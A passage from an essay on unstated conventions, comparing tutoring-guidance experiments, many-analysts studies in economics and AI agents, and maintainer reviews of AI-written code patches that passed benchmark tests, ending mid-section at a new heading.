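The eight steps tell the tutor to find the mistake, acknowledge the child's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give a corrective example, invite another attempt, check understanding and finish with encouragement. None of them is about arithmetic. A novice can follow the step about acknowledging effort after reading it once, and many did. Cho and colleagues found that about 60% of replies from the group given these steps began with something like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% from the group whose list merely recommended a supportive tone.

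By the test of remedies, opening with praise is therefore a convention, specifically a genre norm for messages that correct a child. The middle steps are harder to place. A novice told to "ask probing questions" learns that tutors are supposed to do this, but still needs skill to think of a good question about 6 × 9 + 2. The scores fit this division between convention and skill. The eight-step list and the teachers' framework did not differ significantly on usefulness, but the eight-step list was ahead by 0.818 points on caring. Caring accounted for roughly four-fifths of the overall advantage of 0.517 points, which is an average across the two criteria.

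The service's own tutors were already writing praise with nothing after it. Their reply to the child who answered 11 was "That was a good effort," while the expert's reply began "Ah, almost!" and then counted down six numbers from 15. Wang and colleagues had other teachers compare expert replies with the tutors' originals on a scale from −2 to 2, and the experts' advantage was larger for usefulness (1.19) than for caring (0.86). The online participants and the working tutors were both novices, but many of the participants had to be told to be encouraging, while the tutors had a script for encouragement and often wrote nothing more.

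### Generic advice and advice about essays

Perhaps any sensible advice would have helped as much as the experts' rules. Cho and colleagues tested this, but only with GPT-4o writing the replies. They tried two sets of generic tips on correcting students, from Georgia Highlands College and the University of Michigan, and two sets of tips on helping people with their writing, mostly students working in a second language. They also adapted the writing tips by changing words such as "writing" to "problem-solving". GPT-4o scored its own replies on usefulness, caring and how human they sounded.

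The eight-step guidance beat the writing tips by 0.585 and 0.263 points, and the swapped versions by 0.390 and 0.208. It did not significantly beat either set of generic tips. It scored 0.404 and 0.603 points higher than the generic tips on usefulness, but one generic set scored higher on caring.

This matters for the novices because their advantage over the teachers' framework came from caring. A page of general advice on correcting people kindly might have raised their scores as much as the eight steps did. If so, they were missing a convention of teaching in general, or even of good manners, rather than one specific to math tutoring. The experiment didn't test this, since no novice received the generic tips.

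The essay-writing tips also give a rough idea of how much guidance helps regardless of its content. The eight steps raised the model's score by 0.716 points compared with no guidance, so by subtraction the essay tips raised it by between 0.1 and 0.5 points. Part of any gain from a convention sheet may come from people taking more care because they have something to read.

### A model as judge

To check GPT-4o's scoring, eight people with an average of 35 months' experience tutoring math rated 40 replies. The rank correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's was .707 overall, .787 for caring and .541 for usefulness. The agreement on caring is reassuring because the main result is about caring. A second model, Grok 4 Fast, produced a similar pattern when it scored the novices' replies.

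However, most of the kinds of reply in the sample were model-written, and a correlation across all of them could hide a preference for one kind. Among other studies of teaching, *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) concludes that a model's standard for good tutoring still differs somewhat from educators'. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) found that a model judged learning activities less discerningly than expert teachers did, and notes that model judges are known to favor longer texts and tend toward positive ratings.

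There is a sign of something similar in Cho and colleagues' own figures, where GPT-4o scored the teachers' replies only about 0.04 points above those it had written with no guidance. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, teachers who didn't know who had written each reply gave expert replies twice the overall score of unguided replies from GPT-4 (1.02 against 0.51). GPT-4o is a later model and had a different prompt, so some of the change could be real improvement. But if GPT-4o undervalues the teachers' replies, the novices had a lower score to match.

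Cho and colleagues also changed Wang and colleagues' definition of usefulness, adding that useful replies lead students to correct themselves "rather than directly providing the answer". Many teachers would agree, but the expert who counted from 15 down to 9 gave the child the answer and would score lower under this rule, which the teachers may never have been given. The eight steps ask for probing questions and another attempt, so they fit the new definition better than the teachers' menus, which include "Correct the mistake". The added sentence is itself a tutoring convention, and including it in the criteria changes which tutors look expert.

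Whether to reward caring is also debatable. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025), in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, analyzed replies to 296 dialogues, some of them from the same collection. People had marked each reply on whether it identified the mistake, located it, offered guidance and told the student what to do next. Experts scored higher than novices, but politer replies scored slightly lower than less polite ones to the same student. "That is a good try" acknowledges effort but gives the student almost nothing to work with. The criteria don't measure kindness, so this doesn't contradict Cho and colleagues, but a novice who learned only to open with praise would close much less of the gap on this scale.

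In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) also found gains in children's learning. They ran a randomized trial with 783 working tutors, about half of whom could press a button for suggested replies that a model generated using the teachers' three-step framework. Students whose tutors had the button passed the short test for a lesson in 66% of sessions, against 62% for the other students. Among tutors with low ratings, the figures were 65% with the button and 56% without it. Tutors with the button asked students to explain their thinking about 10% more often and gave generic encouragement about 10% less often. Students did not rate them as more or less caring.

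The framework did little for novices as a reading list but helped when software applied it to the conversation in progress. Because the software also supplied the wording, the trial can't show what tutors would gain from knowing the conventions. It does show that better teaching can come with less praise, which the caring score would miss.

### What a gap of zero means

The figure of −0.088 does not show that the novices caught up. Its interval runs from −0.784 to 0.607, so the teachers could still be ahead by 0.6 points, most of the gap novices had without guidance. Cho and colleagues say in a footnote that their intervals do not establish equivalence. The intervals for the other three lists also include zero, though about half of the original gap remained in those groups. To show that novices matched experts, the researchers would have needed to decide beforehand what difference was small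 enough to ignore, and then recruit enough people to rule out anything larger.

The estimate also depends on whether the model adjusts for participants' age, sex, education and tutoring experience, as the published analysis does. In the unadjusted backup analysis, the gap for the eight-step group was 0.241, so the teachers were slightly ahead after all. The gap was 0.653 for the group given the teachers' framework and 1.051 for the group given no guidance. The differences between groups barely change, and the experiment is much better evidence for them than for how any group compares with the teachers.

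Comparisons with the unguided group have a further problem. Cho and colleagues removed participants who copied out a step instead of replying or who failed an attention check about which steps had been in their guidance. People with no guidance could hardly do either. That group lost one person out of 100, while the others lost between 6 and 15, so it presumably kept more careless participants, which makes any guidance look better than it is. The comparison between the eight steps and the teachers' framework is safer, because those groups lost 9 and 13 people.

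### What the teachers left out

Cho and colleagues interpret their result as support for Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, the surgeons who omitted most of the knowledge and decisions in their lessons also omitted 51% of the actions, and explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* reports that medical experts typically fail to describe about 70% of the critical decisions in a procedure, though it seems to rely on much the same small group of surgical studies.

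The teachers probably left out "Start by praising the effort" because nobody needed to write it down. The advice is easy to put into words, and five of the sample replies that Wang and colleagues publish open with "Great try!" or nearly the same words. The model that saw no dialogues also came up with a supportive tone. The researchers had asked the teachers for caring replies from the start, and when they gave the framework to language models, the prompt also said to respond "in a useful and caring way". Cho and colleagues gave novices the menus, but the instructions they describe don't include that phrase. The teachers who used the framework to label the dialogues also had two meetings and 20 practice problems to learn it. Cho and colleagues call the framework the "human best effort", which is unfair to the teachers because they were never asked to write a guide for beginners.

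The wording of the guidance probably mattered too. Novices did no better with a list that told them to consider the child's confidence than with one that didn't mention it. An instruction like "begin the response by acknowledging the student's effort" is more concrete because it tells them what to type. *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* reported a related finding, that the more specific content cognitive task analysis draws out of experts explained significantly more of its benefit to teaching than the way designers presented that content.

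The source of the convention sheet can change the result of an experiment on the expert–novice gap. If the guidance counts as a convention sheet, the teachers' framework closes 0.414 points of the 0.843-point gap, a reading component of 49%, and the eight-step list closes 0.931 points, or 110%. Without the statistical adjustments, the figures are 38% and 77%. A researcher who only asked experts to write down their conventions would have reported less than half of what the same novices could gain from a better list. Lundeberg had already avoided this problem by basing her guidelines for reading cases on what lawyers did as they read.

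A list drawn from experts' work can also make the reading component look too large. The eight steps include techniques such as giving a corrective example, so some of the gain may come from a small lesson in how to teach. The steps may also have passed on the scoring criteria. If the teachers were still trying to be "useful and caring" when they wrote the replies in the collection, GPT-4o drew its list from the work of people who had been told to be caring, then gave marks for caring to novices who had that list. In that case, the novices without guidance were the only participants who had not been told the scoring criteria, directly or indirectly.

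## Economists given the same question and the same data

Cho and colleagues compared each novice's reply with one teacher's reply to the same child. The comparison is fair only if other experienced teachers would have written something similar. Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, tested for this kind of agreement among economists by giving 146 research teams the same question and survey data. Each team answered three times, with more detailed instructions each time, so the changes between rounds suggest what the field's conventions had left unsettled.

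### A fairly precise question

The teams had to estimate how eligibility for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) affected the chance that people born in Mexico worked full-time, meaning at least 35 hours a week, between 2013 and 2016. The program, which the US government introduced in 2012, let undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children work legally for two years at a time without fear of deportation.

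The question specifies the policy, the people, the outcome and the years, but not the comparison. Full-time work among eligible people may have changed after 2012 for other reasons, such as a growing economy, so economists often compare it with the change over the same years among similar people whom the policy did not cover. For example, if full-time work rose from 60% to 66% among eligible people and from 64% to 65% in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be 5 percentage points, the difference between the two rises. Another comparison group could give another estimate, and researchers also have to decide which characteristics, such as age and education, to adjust for.

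All the participants had done research in applied microeconomics, the branch of economics that estimates effects like this one, and 87% had a PhD. The organizers told them to work as though the question had been their own idea, without trying to match other teams.

In the open round, teams had little more guidance than that. In the fixed-design round, they also had to compare eligible people aged 26 to 30 in June 2012 with people aged 31 to 35 who met every requirement except the age limit. In the clean-data round, teams kept this design and received a file in which the organizers had already marked the members of each group.

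### Three rounds of estimates

| | Open round | Fixed design | Fixed design and clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate (percentage points) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Middle half of estimates | 1.2 to 4.3 | 1.8 to 5.8 | 3.6 to 6.0 |
| Interquartile range of estimates | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Lowest and highest estimate | −4.9 and 66 | −39 and 85 | −81 and 65 |
| Median number of survey records used | 179,960 | 25,414 | 17,382 |
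| Interquartile range of records used | 295,187 | 29,144 | About 0 |

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the results. The first three rows give more weight to estimates with smaller standard errors. Without the weights, the ranges are 3.7, 4.3 and 2.7, and the pattern is the same.

In the open round, most teams estimated that DACA raised full-time work by a few percentage points. They disagreed far more about whom to study. Some used nearly the whole survey, including people very unlike those eligible for DACA, and one analysis included 29.5 million records.

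The fuller instructions changed the typical estimate as well as the spread, with the median almost doubling between the open round and the clean-data round. Teams in the clean-data round automatically agreed on the number of records, because they all had the same file. The narrowing of the estimates is less certain, because none of the planned tests found a statistically significant fall in their variance from one round to a later one. A few extreme results, such as a fall of 81 points in full-time work, may have hidden a real narrowing in the middle. Every team also did the rounds in the same order, so practice could account for some of the change.

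### Experts who did not follow the instructions

Huntington-Klein and Portner expected the fixed design to bring the estimates closer together, but the estimates spread out slightly. In principle, a team that followed the instructions exactly would have had the same people as the organizers' clean file. The median team had about 8,000 records too many.

The organizers read the teams' code to find out why. In their breakdown, 47 of 145 participants matched the definition of the eligible group exactly (they give a lower share, 20–25%, in the text). Some mismatches were tiny, such as counting people who arrived at 16 when the rule was "before their 16th birthday". Among the larger ones, nine researchers did not restrict the group by citizenship, although DACA was only for people without legal status. Four selected non-veterans where the instructions said veterans, probably because they misread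 the survey's number codes.

Researchers who matched the definition exactly tended to report larger effects, similar to those most teams later found in the clean-data round. Many of the others stayed near the open-round estimates. Because the instructions changed only some researchers' estimates, the results formed two clusters, and the middle of the distribution became more spread out.

Much of this was a failure of execution, since the rule about veterans is hard to misunderstand. But some instructions left researchers a choice. Eligible people had to have lived in the United States since June 15, 2007, and many researchers applied this rule using the year of arrival. They then had to decide whether to include people who arrived during 2007, and 58 researchers did while 44 did not.

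The fixed-design instructions were partly like a convention sheet, because they spelled out choices that economists would otherwise have made for themselves. At least two-thirds of the trained researchers did not follow them in full. If novices with a convention sheet do no better than novices without one, they may not have followed it, and the only way to tell is to check their work against the sheet.

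### What the economists agreed on

The field's conventions did settle some choices. Across the three rounds, 82% of the analyses used linear regression, although the outcome was a yes-or-no variable, for which statisticians have specialized methods. Most researchers also adjusted their standard errors, but they differed in how they did it.

There was hardly any convention about which characteristics to adjust for. The 435 submissions contained 333 different sets, and 64% of researchers chose a set that nobody else did. More than half adjusted for state, year, age and sex, but choices beyond these four varied widely.

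The documentation from IPUMS, which distributes the data, recommends weights that make the sample representative of the population, but only a quarter of the analyses used them. A novice who followed the documentation would have done something that most of the experts did not.

Huntington-Klein and Portner conclude that researchers followed a standard where economics had one and diverged where it didn't. They single out data cleaning, which doctoral programs seldom teach and reviewers seldom examine. They think some variation is appropriate, since a researcher may have a good reason to depart from usual practice. But they want researchers to depart from a known template rather than diverge because none exists.

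Neither of the two organizers, who analyzed the question separately with different methods and variables, found that occupation, professional experience or demographic characteristics strongly predicted a researcher's estimates. The one exception was that users of the programming language R produced more outliers than users of the statistical package Stata. Peer review between rounds had no consistent effect either. Researchers also did not seem to have a stable personal approach that led to high or low estimates, because the correlation between a researcher's results in any two rounds was below 0.2.

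Expertise may still matter for this task. The study only compared people who already had professional experience, and complete beginners might have done much worse. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues also found in 2022 that expertise barely predicted results when 73 teams tested one hypothesis about immigration and social policy. More than 95% of the variance in the teams' numerical results remained unexplained even after the organizers coded every decision they could identify.

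### Whether the question was to blame

The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl proposed in 2021 that analysts may disagree because the organizers asked an unclear question and the teams answered different versions of it.

The best-known study of this kind, *Many Analysts, One Dataset* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2017), asked 29 teams whether soccer referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. The typical estimate was that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with very dark skin than for those with very light skin, but individual estimates ranged from slightly lower odds to nearly three times the odds. The teams' expertise, prior beliefs and peer-rated quality of work did not readily explain the differences. The paper concluded that such variation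 may be hard to avoid "even by experts with honest intentions".

Auspurg and Brüderl read the teams' reports and found at least four interpretations of the question:

- Do dark-skinned players get more red cards? A plain comparison answers this, with no adjustments.
- Do referees discriminate? The analyst then has to allow for other reasons for a red card, such as the player's position on the field.
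- What predicts red cards, and is skin tone among the predictors? The analyst can use anything that improves the prediction.
- Is there anything unexpected in the data? Some teams tried unorthodox methods on purpose, to add to the range of findings.

Whether a variable belongs in a model depends on the question. Goals scored may help to predict red cards, but a study of discrimination should leave them out, because a player who is sent off has less time to score.

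Most reports were too vague for Auspurg and Brüderl to sort all the teams by interpretation. They chose the question about discrimination and ran 486 reasonable versions of the analysis, varying which characteristics they adjusted for and how. The median effect, 28% higher odds, was almost the same as the teams'. The standard deviation of the odds ratios was 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the teams.

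Two teams with extreme results account for some of that contrast. The 486 computer-run versions also had no coding errors and all started from the same prepared data, so they left out variation from data cleaning, a limitation Auspurg and Brüderl acknowledged. Their better evidence comes from the 10 teams that had clearly asked about discrimination, whose estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.10. These were real analysts making their own choices, though the group was small and teams that write clear reports may also do more careful work.

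The DACA study partly tested this argument, with mixed results. Specifying the comparison did not bring the estimates together, but most teams had not fully applied the specification. The estimates from researchers who did apply it were closer to the results of the clean-data round. A clear question may therefore be necessary for agreement but not sufficient.

Analysts who agree can also be wrong. Auspurg and Brüderl suspected that the apparent racial bias would disappear if the data included variables such as each player's minutes on the field.

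### Published studies and AI analysts in 2026

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) took a stratified random sample of 100 published studies, which avoids the possible objection that organizers pick questions likely to produce disagreement. At least five researchers reanalyzed the original data for one claim from each study, making 504 reanalyses in all. Of these, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. All the reanalysts supported the original claim in 34 of the 100 studies, and in 37% of the economics studies. The rate was 47% for experiments and 27% for observational studies, which involve more decisions.

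Self-rated statistical expertise made no visible difference here either, though few reanalysts rated themselves low. The reanalysts had seen the original paper, which may have made their choices more alike. The organizers consider vague hypotheses a plausible cause of the disagreement, but they could not test this.

AI agents make it much cheaper to repeat such studies. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents ten years of trading data on a fund that tracks the S&P 500 stock index and asked them to test six hypotheses. On trading volume, the middle half of the estimates covered 10.7 percentage points a year. Nearly all of that spread came from whether agents measured volume in dollars or in shares. When a fund's price rises, its dollar volume grows even if people trade the same number of shares. Among agents that chose the same measure, the middle half of the estimates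 covered at most 0.25 points.

One more word in the question would have removed that disagreement, as Auspurg and Brüderl would expect. The market efficiency hypothesis was different. Researchers measure efficiency in several ways, and agents that made the same choice on the most influential decision still disagreed about as much as the whole group did.

Written reviews from other agents left the spread almost unchanged. It shrank sharply after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but Gao and Xiao attribute the drop largely to imitation.

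Other work with AI agents also suggests that stating the question more precisely helps only up to a point. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents received a dataset, a hypothesis and a definition of the quantity to estimate. Their estimates still ranged from negative to positive after an AI auditor had removed faulty runs, although the researchers had encouraged variety by using different models and prompts. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), two agents tried to reproduce 72 published estimates at five levels of information, from the research question alone to the full methods and code, a design similar to the economists' three rounds. The agents reached the published conclusions without the code but matched the exact numbers only with it.

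An analyst's beliefs may also affect the choices they make where the question leaves room for judgment. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that giving agents different personas was enough to produce opposing conclusions from the same data. The agents also reproduced 72% of the difference between ideological camps among 42 human teams that had studied immigration. The evidence for such an effect in human analysts is disputed. George Borjas and Nate Breznau reported ideological bias, but Auspurg and Brüderl argue that the finding rests on fragile evidence and a coding error. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Breznau and Borjas respond that they had already acknowledged the limits of a small sample and secondary data.

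### Agreement among experts as a ceiling

A novice can misread a request only if experts agree on what it means. If the organizers had graded novices' DACA analyses against one economist's work, they would have taken off points for choices that many other economists also made.

Suppose one economist writes the marking scheme for an open-ended task, and novices score 50 while other economists score 70. That economist would score 100, but the expert–novice gap is 20 points, not 50. A convention sheet that raised novices' scores above 70 would probably be teaching them one person's preferences.

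Researchers therefore need several experts' answers to the same request before they measure what novices miss. The experts should work separately, because Gao and Xiao's agents show how easily imitation can be mistaken for agreement. A researcher can then consider each open choice in turn. A convention sheet for the DACA task would include adjusting standard errors, since most of the economists did it, but not the full set of characteristics to adjust for. The request would have to specify that set, or the markers would have to accept any defensible one.

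Experts agree more on some tasks than on others. The historians Wineburg studied largely agreed about their documents, but software maintainers sometimes reject changes that a project has already accepted. When experts agree, novices have something definite to learn.

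## Maintainers reviewing AI-written code that passed its tests

Like the newcomer to the parse_date library, an AI coding agent usually knows the programming language well but not the project. In March 2026 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often agents' code works but isn't good enough for a project to accept. Four maintainers of well-known open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human ones without knowing which were which.

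### Tests and maintainers as judges

Contributors to open-source projects usually submit work as a pull request, which proposes merging a set of changed lines, called a patch, into the project's main copy of the code. A maintainer reads the patch and merges it or asks for changes. This takes time, so most benchmarks for coding agents use an automated grader instead. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. For each issue, the agent gets the code as it stood before the fix and writes a patch, and the grader runs tests on it. A patch can pass all the tests and still duplicate a function the project already has.

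METR collected patches that five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had already written for this benchmark. It recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one of Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one of pytest (which runs tests), who together covered 95 of the issues. They reviewed the patches on GitHub, in a private copy of each project as it was when the issue was open. They accepted or rejected each patch, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to something they would merge.

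METR counted any patch that failed the automated grader as rejected. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and found only one issue where the grader had failed a valid fix. The five models' passing patches total 265, so these 31 are presumably the rest of the 296 patches.

The maintainers worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had asked the agents for proper ones. The study therefore leaves out one of the best-known conventions for bug fixes, which is to include a test with the fix.

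### Merge rates after the adjustment

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although the projects had already merged all of them. METR treats this figure as the ceiling and divides each model's merge rate by it, so a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. Merge rates averaged 34.9 percentage points below the automated grader's scores before the adjustment and 24.2 points below after it.

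These averages include patches that didn't work. The models passed the grader on about 56% of the issues, so a gap of 35 points means that maintainers accepted patches for about 21%. By this rough calculation, they accepted a little under 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

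The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest may have stricter conventions, or its one reviewer may have been strict. Merge rates also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores across models, but METR considers this only suggestive. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, well within the margin of error, when only models that were the best available at their release are compared.

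### Which rejections concern conventions

Maintainers sorted their rejections into three main groups: patches that did not solve the problem or had bugs, patches that broke other code, and patches with poor code quality, which included verbose code and breaches of the project's standards.

Functional failures have little to do with conventions, since a list of the project's habits would not help an agent that misunderstands a bug. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, these failures made up "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections, even though every patch had passed the tests. Broken code is harder to classify because it may come from a plain mistake or, as with the newcomer's renamed argument, from not knowing a convention.

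That leaves code quality, and only some of those rejections involve conventions. A patch that ignores the project's way of reporting errors breaches a codebase convention, while a needlessly long one may just be clumsy. The count may also miss some breaches, because each rejection was counted only under its main reason, and a patch that didn't work may also have been badly styled.

The reasons patches were rejected changed as the models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the merge rate hardly changed, but many patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on it than the Anthropic models. So a model can get better at writing code that works without always getting better at writing code that maintainers would accept.

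### The smaller study of 2025

METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers an earlier experiment and describes the quality problems in more detail. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from stdlib, a large JavaScript library, and Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Human developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to resolve each one. The agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, but METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

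| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, the problems were about as common in patches that worked as in patches that didn't. With only four working patches, the individual percentages mean little, but the pattern is consistent with knowing how to fix a bug and knowing what a finished fix includes being separate abilities. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a working patch up to standard. However, the reviewers were not maintainers of the projects, and they knew an AI had written every patch they reviewed.

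One task was to write a function that cuts a string by visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes counts as one. The human version counts the characters with the project's existing function, while the agent wrote a new helper. The agent also added three checks that raise an error if an argument has the wrong type. The human version has none, probably because the function belongs to the library's "base" folder, whose functions generally leave such checks to the code that calls them. The request mentioned neither the existing counting function nor the convention about checks, but it linked to a neighboring function that the agent could have used as a model.

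### Patches the projects had already accepted

Maintainers accepted about 32 of the 47 human patches. The projects had previously merged the other 15, which suggests that the people who wrote them were not novices in those projects' conventions.

One explanation is that the conventions have changed. The issues are old, and reviewers may now expect things that nobody asked for at the time. Another is that conventions are partly personal, so one maintainer would have objected to a patch that another merged. The setting may also have mattered, since the reviewers had no automatic checks and rejecting a patch had no consequences.

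Most of the objections were not fundamental. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to something they would merge, and they rated about 85% of the patches at 80% or more. Since they accepted only 68%, at least half of the patches they rejected must have been rated at 80% or more. METR concludes that the last stretch of a review is somewhat subjective.

The study can't separate changes in a project's conventions from reviewers' personal preferences. Scikit-learn had two reviewers, but METR randomly divided the patches between them, so neither reviewed the other's patches. If both had reviewed the same patches, their disagreements would have measured differences in personal taste, because both were applying today's standards.

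The 68% is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't account for this. By the rough averages above, the adjusted gap would be between about 18 and 30 points, so there is a gap either way, but its size is less certain than "24 points" suggests.

Some code-quality rejections reflect only one reviewer's preferences, so the number of rejections is an unreliable count of breached conventions. The adjustment allows for this on average but cannot identify which rejections those were.

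### One attempt without feedback

METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had a single attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after comments, and the human patches in the comparison were final versions that included any such revisions. METR also thinks better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems. The study covers only one benchmark, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training. This could have raised both test scores and merge rates, since the project had already accepted any solution a model remembered.

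Real pull requests are revised during review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human code. This modest difference suggests that feedback makes up for much of what a first attempt lacks, but it doesn't show whether the extra rounds dealt with conventions or bugs. Merged code can still have bugs. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects.

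Merge rates from everyday projects are hard to compare with METR's, partly because reviewers often know that an AI wrote the code. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined changes to files that set up servers and networks. Within the same project, maintainers merged openly AI-written requests less often than human-written ones for nearly every type of change, but this was not the case when the agent's role was undisclosed. Reviewers may have scrutinized the labeled requests more closely, or developers who disclose an agent may supervise it less. A study of conventions needs reviewers who don't know whether an AI wrote the code. METR's reviewers did not know, although METR concedes that they may sometimes have guessed.

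Maintainers do not always enforce written rules, either. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), developers merged 73.5% of AI-written pull requests that reorganized code without changing what it does. Many of the merged requests introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that checks Python code against style rules. Maintainers may therefore care less about a rule that a program can check than about an unwritten habit.

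### Newer models and stricter graders

Models have improved a good deal since late 2025, and some benchmarks now include maintainers' judgment in the grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects defined what they would merge, and spent more than 40 hours on each task. They separated blockers, which would stop a merge, from lesser points of quality, and any solution that fails a blocker scores zero. Several checks correspond to the experienced contributor's list for parse_date. For instance, the agent's own tests must fail on the old code, and the patch must not change more than it needs to.

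One task, from a C++ project, was to send every warning through a new function that adds the word "warning" and prints to the error output. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. Users would see the same text either way. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made sending the whole message through the function a blocking requirement, so the solution failed.

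This looks like a convention of the field. Experienced programmers avoid relying on two things staying the same when the code doesn't guarantee it, and they rarely need to say so. The agent also had the project's written guidelines on testing, formatting and style, but they didn't cover this.

In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on the benchmark's 100 hardest tasks, 34.3%. By October, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on a revision of that benchmark and 45.5% on a new version with larger tasks and more blockers. These scores combine correctness with conventions, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall comes from each. *SWE-Gate* (2026) tests the two separately. Its 303 repair tasks, taken from 75 projects, have one set of tests for function and another for the extra requirements that maintainers raise in review, such as keeping a project's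 established way of signaling errors.

### Instruction files for agents

Many projects now write down some of their conventions for agents in a file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It sits in the project's main folder, and most agent programs load it automatically. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes a 21-line file from a bioinformatics library that covers running commands, code style and where things are. These files are the closest thing to a convention sheet in everyday use, although they also contain facts about the project.

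Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these instruction files help coding agents. They ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such a file. Each agent attempted each task with the developers' file, with a file generated by its own model, and with no file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and the generated files lowered it by about 2, but neither change was statistically significant. The developers' files performed significantly better than the generated ones. Costs rose with both kinds of file, by over 20% with the generated ones.

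Unlike many of the economists in the DACA study, the agents mostly followed the instructions, and a researcher can usually confirm this from the record of their actions. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the code.

The result is weak evidence about conventions, though, because Gloaguen and colleagues designed the tests to pass any implementation that solves the described problem, so a patch in the project's own style scored no higher than one that ignored it. They also found many of the original requests too vague to test, so they had a model rewrite them as detailed specifications. This made the grading fairer, but it also made many of the choices that a convention would otherwise have settled. They advise developers to limit the files to what the project's documentation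 doesn't already cover, such as unusual coding practices, but their scoring couldn't reward that content.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on 17 tasks from three projects. Both agents attempted 15 of the tasks. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times under each condition.

| Guidance | Claude Code passed | Codex passed |
|---|---|---|
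| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file in every prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Files to consult when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of the differences was significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculates that a study with 17 tasks would miss even a 30-point improvement more than 40% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point improvement would take 120 to 200 tasks.

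Khatri also examined the attempts that came closest to passing, and attributes the failures to skill. In one, the agent built the right feature but introduced a bug. In another, the task called for renewing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after the login had failed. Khatri calls this a poor design choice that no file would have corrected. It could also be a misreading, because an agent may know both designs but not which one the project required. A line in the file about renewing tokens early would have made that clear, but someone would have had to think of including it.

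The clearest effect of a written instruction was on how the agents worked. The file for opshin, a compiler, warns that running all the tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the complete set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning and 2.44 times with the file in every prompt, and its attempts took about a quarter less time with the file. The comparison covers only a handful of tasks, its results were not statistically significant, and Codex was no faster with the file. Still, Claude seems to have learned from one sentence to run only the relevant tests, which a contributor would know to do after a month of working on opshin.

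## Unstated requirements in tests of AI agents

The opshin project has to tell contributors how long its full tests take, but it doesn't have to tell them that a fix should not break outside programs. People who build tests for AI agents have to decide whether a competent reader should have inferred each unstated requirement or whether the author should have stated it. If they get this wrong, they penalize agents for failing to guess, or excuse them for not knowing the field's conventions.

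### A vote among models

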